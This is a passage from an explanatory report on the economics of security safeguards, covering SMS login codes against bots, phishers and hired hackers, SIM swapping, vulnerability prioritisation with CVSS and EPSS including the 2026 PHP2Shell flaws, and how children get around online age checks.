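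ENISA expects tools to become cheaper and easier to get, so it plans to keep updating its price limits and its list of known attacks. Certificates also expire, and the one for the repaired Infineon chip lasts five years. These measures help with attacks that have become public, but they did nothing about Infineon's flaw until an outsider found it.

A third criticism is that a laboratory may hesitate to fail a good customer. According to a BSI certification report (2025), a vendor or distributor, called the sponsor, requests the certification. The sponsor normally also pays the laboratory. The main protection is that another body makes the final decision. In Germany, a government agency issues the certificate, and according to BSI the laboratories need official approval.

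The Infineon case is weak evidence of bias. Roche took two years, on and off, to find the flaw, while an evaluation lasts a few months. Eighty evaluations together took far longer than he did, but not all of them were fresh searches. For example, the October 2024 certificate came from the fifth recertification of the same product. Laboratories that honestly followed the usual plan could all have missed the flaw. A better test would be to give several laboratories a product with a known flaw, without telling them which product it was, and compare their scores.

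The last criticism is that the score doesn't include how often people would attempt an attack. It also leaves out what an attacker would gain. A card that opens a hotel gym and one that authorises large bank transfers could both score 32, though far more people would want to copy the second.

Defenders of the score can fairly reply that, as with safes, testing can't show how often criminals will try. They can add that banks and governments can combine the score with their own fraud records. A separate ENISA method for assessing risk across a whole industry takes a similar approach. It estimates probability in one step and uses attack potential in another to choose how strong the protection should be.

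## Login codes sent by text message: one safeguard against three kinds of attacker

Google's login records from 2018 show how well codes sent by text message protected accounts against three classes of attacker. A large email provider records every attempt to log in, so it can observe what criminals do, whereas a laboratory that tests smart cards has to estimate how hard an attack would be for them.

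The code is a second proof of identity. Someone who enters the right password from an unfamiliar device must also type a short code that the website texts to the owner's phone. A criminal who has bought a million stolen passwords doesn't have the owners' phones.

Criminals can get around the code in several well-known ways. They can trick the owner into typing it into a fake login page, then use it on the real one before it expires. They can also deceive a mobile operator into moving the owner's number to a SIM card they control (SIM swapping), or infect the owner's computer and take over a session that is already logged in. So text codes can be intercepted, and they could have been for every account in Google's data.

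### Google's measurements

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined what happened when Google asked suspected hijackers for a second proof of identity. The data, from February to May 2018, cover 300,000 requests to bots, which try leaked or guessed passwords on huge numbers of accounts. Another 50,867 requests went to phishers, who collect passwords in bulk through fake login pages, and 453 went to targeted attackers, who were after 214 particular accounts.

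The table gives the share of requests that the attackers failed to answer correctly, including those they gave up on.

| Second proof | Bots stopped | Bulk phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the place of the last login | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |
| Giving the owner's phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Tapping "yes" on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
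| Security key | 100% | 100% | Both of two cases |

A bot can't ask the account's owner for the answer to a security question, so even a weak question stops it. Such questions do badly against phishers, who can use a fake login page to ask for a phone number as easily as for a password. Text codes do much better, but targeted attackers still got past them 24% of the time, six times as often as bulk phishers. Doerfler and colleagues think the targeted attackers had better tools and could spend more time on each victim.

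The prompt on the phone probably does better than the text code because it shows which device is trying to log in and where it is. An owner in Leeds may notice that the request comes from another country. A text code doesn't show this information, and it can stay valid for hours.

A security key, such as the YubiKey that Roche cloned, checks the website's address and doesn't respond to a fake one. This is a better reason to trust keys than the study's 100% figures, which have error margins of 25 points or more because the study contains so few attacks on accounts with keys.

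An average over all attackers would hide most of the difference between the kinds of attacker. If every attacker in the sample had faced a text code, the codes would have stopped 99.4% of attempts. If the codes had stopped no targeted attacks, the figure would still have been 99.3%, because bots made so many of the attempts.

Google's figures have other weaknesses. They cover only attackers whom Google identified. Some bots may only have been checking whether a password worked, without trying to get in, which would make the codes look more effective than they are. Google also asked each user for the strongest proof that the account allowed, so the people with text codes differed from those with only a security question. Still, a later study could refute Google's figures, and Herley asks that claims about security be open to refutation.

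### What a hired hacker costs

Some criminals will break into an email account for a fee. For *Hack for Hire*, Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues posed as customers of 27 such services and asked them to break into 34 Gmail accounts. Each account's fictitious owner had a website, a spouse or colleague, a mailbox full of adapted old business emails, and login codes by text message switched on.

Ten services never replied, and twelve replied but made no attempt. One of these twelve displayed a progress bar that reached 100%, then demanded money to unlock a password it had never obtained. Five services attacked, nearly always with emails that led to a fake Google page. They sent an average of about ten emails per victim, over up to 25 days. Three of the five logged in and charged between $307 and $460 per account. A fourth delivered a password for $100, took more money to get past the text code,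 then stopped answering.

The researchers played the victims and sometimes typed the codes into the fake pages themselves, so their purchases show what the services could do to somebody who fell for the trick, but not how many people would fall for it. To find that out, Google searched its records for logins by the same three services and found 372 real targets in seven months of 2018. The hackers produced a valid text code for only 34% of accounts.

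That is a better result for the codes than the 76% in Google's table would suggest. The hackers typically tried each account about seven times. If a code independently stopped 76% of attempts, at least one of seven would succeed 85% of the time. The two figures come from different samples. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the attempts weren't independent, since an owner who recognises the first fake page will probably recognise the next six.

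The codes also raised the price of hiring a hacker. Services roughly doubled their fee when they discovered that an account had a second factor. One service tripled its advertised price for Gmail, from $123 in 2017 to $384 in October 2018, which Mirian and colleagues suggest was due to better protection and a shrinking market. Some customers who would have paid $123 to read a former partner's email presumably wouldn't pay $384, so the codes deterred them before any attack began. Nobody knows how many such customers there were.

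At the observed rate, the three services would have attacked about 640 accounts a year, while ordinary phishing kits were affecting more than 12 million people a year. The count of 372 is a minimum, since it leaves out people who ignored the emails, and other hackers were also active. Google's summary of the research, *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), estimated that about one user in a million faced this level of risk, from groups that charged around $750.

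### Why criminals leave most weak accounts alone

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley try to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although most are careless about security. An attacker who has chosen one victim can search for whatever that person has neglected, so the victim is only as safe as their weakest precaution. But an attack on millions of people, such as trying dogs' names as passwords, has to be profitable on average, and everyone's precautions together lower the average profit. Careful users therefore give careless ones some protection.

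In slides for a conference talk, Overson put the cost of trying a stolen password at less than $0.002 and the success rate at 0.2% to 2%. If a criminal tries 100,000 passwords at $0.002 each and 1% of them work, the criminal spends $200 and can get into 1,000 accounts. If 990 of these are worth $2 each and ten are worth $1,000 each, the total gain is $11,980, or about $12 per account.

If the website also sends text codes, and getting past each one takes $20 worth of work, attacking all 1,000 accounts costs another $20,000. The criminal then loses about $8,000 even if every attack succeeds. Ten of the accounts would have brought in $1,000 each, but the criminal can't tell which ten, so the codes protect those accounts too.

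The ten valuable accounts lose this protection if their owners boast online about their investments, because the criminal can then attack only those ten for $200 and make $10,000. If somebody sells a tool that cuts the cost of getting past a code from $20 to $5, attacking all 1,000 accounts becomes profitable again, even though 990 of them are worth only $2 each.

Google's data fit this explanation. Doerfler and colleagues started with 400,000 Google accounts whose passwords phishers had stolen, and only about a fifth had any new logins during the three months. The thieves clearly didn't try to get into every account they could. They may have been saving the rest for later, or may have wanted the passwords for other websites.

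*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares the reach of mass and targeted attacks. One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. An attacker who spent an hour on each victim, at the minimum wage, could reach only 386 people for that money. To match the return per dollar of effort of an attacker with spam's reach, the targeted attacker needs victims worth about 900,000 times as much on average. Herley concludes that targeted attacks make sense only when a few people have most of the value and the attacker can see who they are.

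### Hijacked phone numbers

SIM swapping is an attack of this kind, because somebody has to deal with the phone company about each victim. For a time, at least, that wasn't hard. Lee, Kaiser and colleagues tested five American prepaid operators and found that all of them used insecure checks (*An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, 2020). According to PhoneArena, the researchers opened ten accounts with each operator, and three operators failed all ten tests.

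The researchers measured how often their own SIM swap attempts worked on prepaid accounts, and criminals may do better or worse with other customers. The acting head of the US telecoms regulator later went beyond this evidence by citing the study as showing that four out of five SIM swap attempts in the country succeed. The regulator adopted stricter rules for operators in November 2023.

A method that worked this well might have led to a flood of thefts. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists the complaints that its internet crime centre received:

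| Year | SIM swap complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,075 | $48.8 million | $45,400 |
| 2024 | 982 | $26.0 million | $26,500 |
| 2025 | 971 | $17.4 million | $17,900 |

The 971 complaints in 2025 were fewer than one in a thousand of all the complaints the centre received, and roughly three per million Americans. Many victims don't complain to the FBI, but even if only one in 20 did, the average person's annual risk would be about one in 17,000.

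Losses fell by almost two-thirds in two years, while the number of complaints fell by only a tenth. The new rules may have helped, but a few very large thefts can also change the total greatly. Group-IB's *What Is a SIM Swap?* mentions a single ring that stole $400 million in a case connected with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That is more than four times the losses reported to the FBI in all three years. Commsrisk, a trade publication, says that SIM swappers in rich countries put considerable effort into researching and choosing their victims, as Herley's argument would predict.

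In Britain, by contrast, SIM-swap cases rose by 38% in 2025, according to Cavaglieri's *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud* (2026). The fraud prevention service Cifas reports in *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) that cases then rose by 402% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) gives the number as 4,109, which implies about 820 in the same months of 2025. The British figures come from a national fraud database and the American ones from victims' complaints, so they can't be used to tell which country has more SIM swapping. But a British bank that relied on the rate from the first half of 2025 would have underestimated the rate a year later by a factor of five, even if text codes had become no easier to intercept.

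Criminals also have easier ways to get a code than taking over a phone number. For example, they can persuade the owner to read it out, without having to deceive the phone company. In 2025 the FBI received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover, a type of fraud it connects with criminals who pose as a bank's support staff. The victims lost $359.7 million, about 21 times the losses from SIM swaps.

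### Rented phishing kits and passkeys

Google's figures are from 2018, and the one for bulk phishers is probably out of date. Bulk phishers got past only 4% of text codes then, largely because most of them, unlike the hired hackers, had no means of using a code before it expired. In six of the nine attacks that Mirian and colleagues describe, the hackers tried the stolen password on Google at once, apparently with an automated tool. Two services used the same web address for their fake pages, which suggests they shared a supplier.

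Criminals can now rent phishing kits that show the victim a fake page, pass the password and the code to the real website within seconds, and keep the session open for the criminal. The kits take little skill to use, so people who send phishing emails by the million can now use a method that once distinguished targeted attackers. The 96% in Google's table is therefore likely to be too high for today's phishers. The 100% for bots should have held up better, because a bot that only tries leaked passwords doesn't trick the victim into entering the code.

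American government guidance now discourages text codes without forbidding them. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (July 2025) classes them as "restricted". According to TypingDNA, a company that sells an alternative, codes sent over the phone network were the only method in that category when the guidelines were published. Organisations that use them must offer another method and plan for a move to something stronger. The label applies regardless of the attacker, but requiring an alternative lets people at high risk choose a stronger method while others keep using text codes until they are ready to switch.

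Stricter checks would also make it harder for legitimate users to log in. When Google asked a random sample of users for a second proof, 38% didn't have their phone to hand, according to Thomas and Moscicki. Over 97% of users in the study got into their accounts within a short time, but for a service with a billion users, the remaining 3% would be 30 million people.

Passkeys avoid part of this problem. A passkey is a secret key that a phone, computer or password manager stores and uses only with the website it belongs to. The owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Like a security key, it gives a fake page nothing a criminal can pass on, and hijacking the owner's phone number doesn't help either. Apple, Google and Microsoft have built passkeys into their products, so many people can now use them without buying a separate device.

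A passkey doesn't help much if the website still lets people recover an account with a text code, because an attacker can claim to have lost the passkey. In 2018 Google's system already addressed a similar problem at login by not letting anyone who failed a strong check switch to a weaker kind. Malware is harder to deal with. One of the hired services sent a program to control the victim's computer remotely. It failed, but Mirian and colleagues warn that taking over a logged-in session would get around any second factor.

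### Advice for different people

For most people, a text code is far better than a password alone. It stops bots, by far the most common attackers, and makes the account more expensive to attack than it is likely to be worth. A passkey or a prompt is a better choice for anyone who can use one, mainly because of the rented kits. Anyone who can't is better off keeping the text code, even though criminals can intercept it, because it still stops the bots.

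The same code is poor protection for a journalist with confidential sources. Suppose hired hackers target one in a million ordinary users each year and get past the text code in 34% of cases. An ordinary user's yearly risk from hired hackers is then about one in three million. If a journalist who investigates organised crime has a one in 20 chance of being targeted each year, the risk is 1.7%, or about one in 60. Thomas and Moscicki advised journalists, activists, business leaders and political campaign teams to join Google's Advanced Protection Program, its strongest form of account security. Security keys or passkeys would stop most hired hackers, but not a government that can put spyware on the journalist's phone, because it doesn't need to log in.

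Someone with $1 million in cryptocurrency is a target for thieves, who can keep what they steal because no bank can reverse the transfer. Even a 1% chance of stealing it is worth $10,000, many times what a hired hacker charges. The owner should protect both the exchange account and the email account linked to it with security keys or passkeys, keep a spare key, and remove the phone number as a way to recover either account. Keeping the money secret also helps, because criminals have little reason to spend even an hour on someone they don't know is rich. Investors can often avoid attention this way, unlike journalists, who have to work under a known name.

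## Software flaws: severity compared with actual exploitation

Google can count attacks on its own accounts, but nobody has such complete records of attacks on other software. Companies have more flaws than they can fix, so they still have to decide which to fix first. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies, which fixed a median of 15.5% of their open flaws each month.

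Most publicly known flaws have an ID number on an international list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The software's maker normally publishes a fix, called a patch. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a flaw to attack. For each flaw on the list, defenders can look up one score for how bad an attack would be and another for how likely one is.

### Severity, forecast and record

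The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. The widely published "base" score combines the harm an attack could do with how easy the attack is, for example whether the attacker needs a password or has to trick a user. Scores of 7 or more count as high or critical. The base score doesn't change when somebody publishes a working exploit, and it doesn't account for how many people want to attack.

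The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes new scores every day. A score of 5% means a 5% chance that sensors somewhere in the world will record an attempt, not a 5% chance that a given company will be attacked. As *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out, EPSS leaves out both the harm an attack would do and the other defences a company has, so the score alone can't give an expected loss.

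The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions in 2026 by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 it gives for 2025. Since June 2026, federal agencies have had to set their deadlines for fixing flaws by four questions, listed in Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026): whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and how much control a successful attacker gets. In the worst case, agencies have three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether anyone has already broken in.

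### How forecasters train and test the model

Jacobs and colleagues describe the third version of EPSS. Four organisations supplied 6.4 million records from intrusion detectors and decoy servers, each showing an attempt to exploit a particular flaw on a particular day. The records run from July 2016 to December 2022 and cover 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of those published by then.

The forecasters also collected up to 1,477 facts about each flaw, such as its age, the software's maker, its CVSS ratings, whether exploit code was public and how often people mentioned the flaw on Twitter. A program then built a series of decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about these facts. It fitted each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

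For the final test, they trained the model on data up to the end of October 2022, had it score every flaw as of 1 December, and compared the scores with the attempts that sensors recorded over the next 30 days. If the forecasts are well calibrated, attackers should try to exploit about 10% of the flaws with a 10% score. One measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an attempt as 1 and no attempt as 0. The model scored 0.016, while giving every flaw the average chance, about 4%, would have scored 0.039. The forecasts are the kind of claims Herley asks for, because a month of attack data can refute them.

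### Coverage and efficiency

Jacobs and colleagues judge a patching policy by two numbers:

Coverage = exploited flaws patched ÷ all exploited flaws

Efficiency = exploited flaws patched ÷ all flaws patched

Suppose there are 100,000 flaws and attackers exploit 1.4% of them, or 1,400. The table applies to these flaws each policy's published coverage and the share of all flaws that policy requires a defender to patch.

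| Policy | Flaws patched | Exploited flaws patched | Exploited flaws missed | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch everything | 100,000 | 1,400 | 0 | 1.4% |
| Patch if severity is 7 or more | 58,100 | 1,149 | 251 | 2.0% |
| Patch if the forecast is 8.8% or more | 7,300 | 1,148 | 252 | 15.7% |
| Patch if the forecast is 36% or more | 3,500 | 949 | 451 | 27.1% |

Patching by forecast catches as many exploited flaws as patching by severity, with an eighth as many patches. Patching by severity is still better than patching at random, since 58,100 random patches would catch only about 813 of the 1,400 exploited flaws. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), an early paper on the system, similarly reports that attackers exploited 9.5% of the flaws in its sample with the maximum severity of 10, compared with 4.2% of all flaws.

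The table's efficiency figures are lower than the published ones because the table assumes that 1.4% of flaws are exploited, while attackers tried to exploit about 4% in the test month. At the strictest cut-off, the published efficiency was 78.5%. The 1.4% also covers only one year's new flaws, whereas the test covered every flaw ever published. The eightfold reduction in work is a better guide than any single row.

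CISA's catalogue did much worse on coverage. Patching only the flaws on it would have meant fixing 0.5% of all flaws, with an efficiency of 53.2%. It would have covered just 5.9% of the flaws that attackers tried that month. A company that waits for a flaw to appear in the catalogue does little unnecessary work but leaves most of the flaws that attackers try unpatched.

The current version of EPSS came out in June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it scores 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for the previous version on the same data. A random guess scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. Empirical Security helps build the model and sells support for it, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

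### Twice as many flaws in 2026

Cornelißen reports that by 13 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026, or about 1.4% of the total, a share the company describes as stable.

Because the total number of flaws has doubled, a stable share means twice as many dangerous ones. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 670 of the 2025 flaws and 1,400 of the 2026 flaws. A team responsible for all this software would have had to patch about 28,000 flaws in 2025 and 58,000 in 2026 if it chose them by severity, or about 3,500 and 7,300 if it chose them by the forecast. Each company uses only a fraction of the world's software, but if that fraction is typical, its workload has doubled as well.

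The share of published flaws that attackers exploit may not be stable. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that Cisco Talos researchers found published flaws rose by 105% in a year while additions to CISA's catalogue rose by 37%. On those figures, the exploited share fell by a third. That would make sense if attackers already had more flaws than they had time to use.

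The counts differ widely. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers found only 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, though this was already more than the 127 they found in all of 2025. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of published flaws without giving attackers anything new. The 1.4% figure therefore shows roughly how rare exploitation is, but it is a poor way to detect small changes in that rate.

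### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Calif's *php2shell* (2026) describes two flaws in PHP that the security firms Calif and Wiz found with OpenAI. The flaws let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password, and each had a severity of 9.2. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of PHP maintainers had known of the problem for two years.

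Details and a demonstration of the flaw leaked on 20 October, a day before the patch. Many people in the industry expected mass attacks. Warnings filled the headlines and social media, and organisations around the world hurried to respond (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*).

Attempts began before the patch. OffSeq's decoy servers received their first suspicious request about 16 hours before it (*PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) puts the first attempts on 17 October, which would mean somebody had the method before it leaked.

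The expected mass break-ins didn't follow, mainly because no public exploit worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses that tried to exploit the flaws in the first five days. Half of them sent a single request, although the known methods need several requests to the same server, and only 24 sent ten or more to any one sensor. About a third of the addresses appeared within five hours on one day. Most of those had attacked a different flaw earlier in the year, so CrowdSec thinks somebody redirected an existing fleet of machines to PHP for a morning. The fleet did not return to attack PHP again.

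By 26 October a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on his own decoy servers, which he had deliberately made easy to attack, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The security firm Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement that an attack on a European government agency was connected to the PHP2Shell flaws. Another firm, Trail of Bits, had an exploit that it said worked on normal servers, but kept it private.

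On 25 October a group with suspected links to China took over 25 servers, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Reports that there had been no confirmed break-ins were therefore already out of date. The group had found about 19,000 firewalls with control pages open to the internet, got version details from about 5,000, and picked 240 in four places that ran the right version of PHP. It attacked these with an exploit it had written for that make of firewall, then concentrated on three servers connected with the US government.

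This episode shows how much a forecast's accuracy depends on what counts as "exploited". EPSS counts any recorded attempt, including failed attempts and those against servers that don't have the flaw. By that definition, a forecast close to 100% would have been right from the first day, although a typical website faced little danger that week. The forecast was also unavailable when site owners needed it most, because EPSS scores only published flaws, and these two got their CVE entries 26 minutes before the patch came out.

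Site owners deciding whether to shut down as a precaution did not know whether a reliable exploit existed. Suppose closing until the patch arrives would cost a site $50,000 and a break-in would cost it $5 million. Closing is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in before the patch is above 1%. With a leaked demonstration and so many possible targets, a large organisation could reasonably have put the chance that high. A small shop that would lose $5,000 by closing and $100,000 in a break-in would have needed a chance above 5% to justify closing.

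In a December review, Irei considers whether the industry overreacted. The calm first week doesn't settle the question, partly because thousands of owners patched quickly and partly because the danger continued. Arghire (2026) reports in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that researchers disclosed another flaw in November that reopened the same attack route.

### What AI has made cheaper

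VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase in published flaws to people searching code with AI. Microsoft used to publish about 100 advisories a month. By Talos's count, it published 975 in September 2026 and 1,415 in October. Output could hardly have grown so fast unless finding a flaw had become much cheaper, though these figures don't measure cost. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code.

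Discovery has so far grown faster than exploitation. Attackers had already used three of the flaws in Microsoft's September release and one of those in October's. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July VulnCheck put the exploited share of AI-discovered flaws at about 1%. After a flaw is found, someone still has to turn it into an exploit that works on real systems and have a reason to use it.

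The evidence on how much skill an attacker needs is mixed. After the PHP leak, people posted hundreds of supposed exploits online, but very few were genuine. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake exploits written by AI are now common whenever a flaw makes the news, and that many other postings contain no exploit code at all. A layman can easily get something that looks like an exploit, but it probably won't work.

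Skilled attackers seem to gain more from AI. The group that attacked the firewalls had Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, on its machines, along with nearly 40 scripts whose style suggested that AI had helped write them. The group also developed its exploit in a laboratory first, so AI probably made a capable team faster rather than replacing its expertise.

Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly on flaws that already have a patch. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maker changed and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. This makes slow patching more dangerous. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Attacks come much sooner when a demonstration exploit is public. The security company CrowdStrike found that 88%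 of such attacks began within 48 hours of the exploit's publication.

### Prices for exploits against hard targets

Some companies buy secret exploits and sell them on, mostly to governments. In 2015 one broker, Zerodium, offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. In 2024 another, Crowdfense, offered between $5 million and $7 million. The increase suggests that iPhones have become harder to break into, although government demand may also have risen. These are advertised offers, and brokers may pay different amounts.

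An exploit that costs $6 million and works on 100 people before Apple fixes the flaw costs $60,000 per victim. A government might pay that to read a dissident's messages. A criminal stealing from ordinary bank accounts would lose money, because the average theft would bring in less than that. The exploit's price indicates how much an attacker needs to spend only if there is no cheaper way in. An attacker might instead use publicly known flaws against a phone that hasn't been updated for a year, or trick the victim into giving away a password.

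The prices brokers pay for phone flaws could also help measure the effect of AI. If AI made these flaws easy to find and exploit, brokers should eventually offer less for them. But phone makers can use the same tools to remove flaws, which would push prices up.

### Objections to the forecasts

Critics object first that nobody sees all the exploitation. In November 2026, VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records program, in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began to exploit five newly published flaws within 24 hours. Over the next few weeks they made more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, none of which was in CISA's catalogue. An organisation whose decoys ran other software might have recorded none of these attacks.

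Undercounting would have to be enormous to make exploitation common. Even if VulnCheck's catalogue misses two exploited flaws for every one it lists, only about 4% of flaws are exploited. Undercounting could do more harm to EPSS's forecasts, because EPSS gets its training data and its test results from the same kinds of sensor. Exploitation that those sensors can't detect is missing from both, so the model can look well calibrated while it underestimates the risk from the flaws involved.

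Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their sensors don't detect everything, but they say their partners run hundreds of thousands of sensors around the world and that the data plausibly represent mass exploitation of systems connected to the public internet. They don't claim this for medical devices, cars or industrial equipment. They also can't distinguish criminals from researchers testing for the flaw, though they think researchers account for little of the activity.

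That reply leaves out targeted attacks. In October, the group combined the PHP flaws with a Linux flaw to take full control of the firewalls. The Linux flaw is useful only to an attacker who already has access, and sensors at the edge of a network are poor at detecting its use. Its severity score was 7.8, lower than those of the PHP flaws, and separate scores don't show what an attacker can do by combining flaws. A government office or defence contractor should therefore patch exposed equipment quickly even when the forecast is low. For a company that mainly faces mass attacks, the forecast is a better guide than severity.

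The last objection is that past attacks may be a poor guide when the cost of attacking is falling. The forecasters respond by updating the scores daily and retraining the model regularly. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) notes that this can make scores volatile, so a flaw that a team has safely put off fixing may become urgent overnight. Retraining also works only after attackers have changed their behaviour and sensors have recorded the change.

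Outsiders can watch for this problem even though FIRST doesn't release the model or its data, because anyone can download the scores for any past day. If AI made exploitation much more common, attackers might start trying to exploit 30% of the flaws that were given a 10% chance. A security company with its own decoys could detect this within a month or two.

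## Age checks online: a safeguard that many children can get around

Someone trying to get past an online age check is often a child with little money and no technical training, but plenty of free time and friends who share what works. Many succeed. Recent laws in the UK and Australia have led to studies of how often children get past the checks and what the checks achieve despite this.

### What the two laws require

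In the UK, pornography sites must use "highly effective" checks to keep out anyone under 18. This duty has applied since January 2025 to sites that publish their own material and since July 2025 to sites where users upload it, according to the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Asking visitors to tick a box or enter a date of birth isn't enough. A site can instead estimate a visitor's age from a face scan, compare their face with a photo ID or check a credit card, among other methods.

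Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms in Australia have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists ten platforms that it believes the law covers, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, in *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). Platforms that persistently fail to comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million, and the government plans to double that maximum, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Children and parents face no penalty, and children can still watch videos on some platforms without logging in. The UK government plans its own restrictions for under-16s from spring 2027.

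Both laws place the duty on companies, so a company can comply even if some children get past its checks. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* explains that the regulator has to prove more than the fact that some children got through to take a platform to court.

### How many children try, and how many succeed

The common objection to age-check laws is that children will use a virtual private network (VPN), borrow somebody's identity or go to another site. A VPN sends a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, so a website may treat a visitor in Cardiff as if they were in a country with no age checks. Some people have passed checks with the faces of video game characters, according to Coda Story's *The global battle to age gate the internet*.

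Children use all three routes. To judge how much this weakens the law, a government needs to know what share of children try, what share succeed, how long it takes, what they do instead, and how many were never looking for the content.

For BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), commissioned by the UK government, researchers surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026.

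| What children say they have done | Share of all children surveyed |
|---|---|
| Tried to get around an age check | 53% |
| Succeeded at least once | 39% |
| Succeeded by pretending to be someone else | 24% |
| Succeeded by changing their apparent location | 10% |
| Chosen a site, app or game because it had no age check | 37% |

About three-quarters of the children who tried therefore succeeded at least once. But the survey covers every kind of age check, including tick boxes, and every kind of service, including games and messaging apps. The most common way to pretend to be someone else was to enter a false date of birth, which wouldn't work on a pornography site that complies with the law. At most about 4% of all the children had borrowed someone's identification. So the 39% is a poor estimate of how many children can get past a face scan or an ID check.

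Most children who got around a check said that their method was easy, including 64% of those who had changed their apparent location. They had most often learned it from friends, so a whole class can use a method that one child found. The survey didn't measure how long a bypass took, but Ofcom's records of children's browsing give some idea.

### What children do on pornography sites

Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) used software to track the devices of 701 UK children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each, between October 2025 and March 2026. Of these children, 8% opened a pornography site. About half of that 8%, 26 children, opened at least one site without age checks, and the rest opened only sites with them. Most of the children who opened a pornography site reached one directly from a search engine at least once, which suggests that they were looking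 for one.

A 14-year-old boy searched Google for "video for age verification", apparently hoping to fool a face scan. He looked at the results for two minutes without opening any, then searched for "porn" and opened a site that had no age check, so he didn't need to get past one. In May 2026, Ofcom found that a third of Google's first-page results for general pornography searches led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked UK visitors.

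Announcing its findings, Ofcom calls age checks "an effective deterrent" and points out that 87% of the children's visits to pornography sites lasted less than 30 seconds. This is weak evidence because short visits are common whether or not a site checks ages. On the two most popular sites without checks, 58% and 75% of visits lasted less than ten seconds, compared with 41% on Pornhub, which for most of the study required an age check before showing anything. Also, a child who leaves because of a check has been prevented from viewing the site, rather than deterred from trying.

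Five children visited pornography sites both in this study and in an earlier one, done before the user-upload sites had to check ages. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, which is better evidence that the check there worked. But four of the five visited more pornography sites than before. In the earlier study, one boy spent 26 minutes on Pornhub and visited no other pornography site. In the later one, he spent an hour on 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one without a check. Five children are too few to show what is typical, but the boy's case shows that a check can keep a child off one site without reducing the time spent on pornography.

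The study has other gaps. It left out children over 14, who are more likely to look for pornography. Turning on a VPN on an iPhone also switched off the tracker, so some bypasses will be missing. Ofcom changed its methods between the two studies, so nobody can compare the 8% with an earlier figure to see whether the law reduced it.

### Adults in the traffic figures

Pornhub said that its UK visitors fell by 77% after the checks began, according to the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*. Ofcom estimated that visits to all pornography sites fell by almost a third in the first three months. Most of the visitors who left were presumably adults, who may not want to scan their faces. Some went to other sites, some used a VPN and some gave up. So we can't tell from these falls how many children the law protected.

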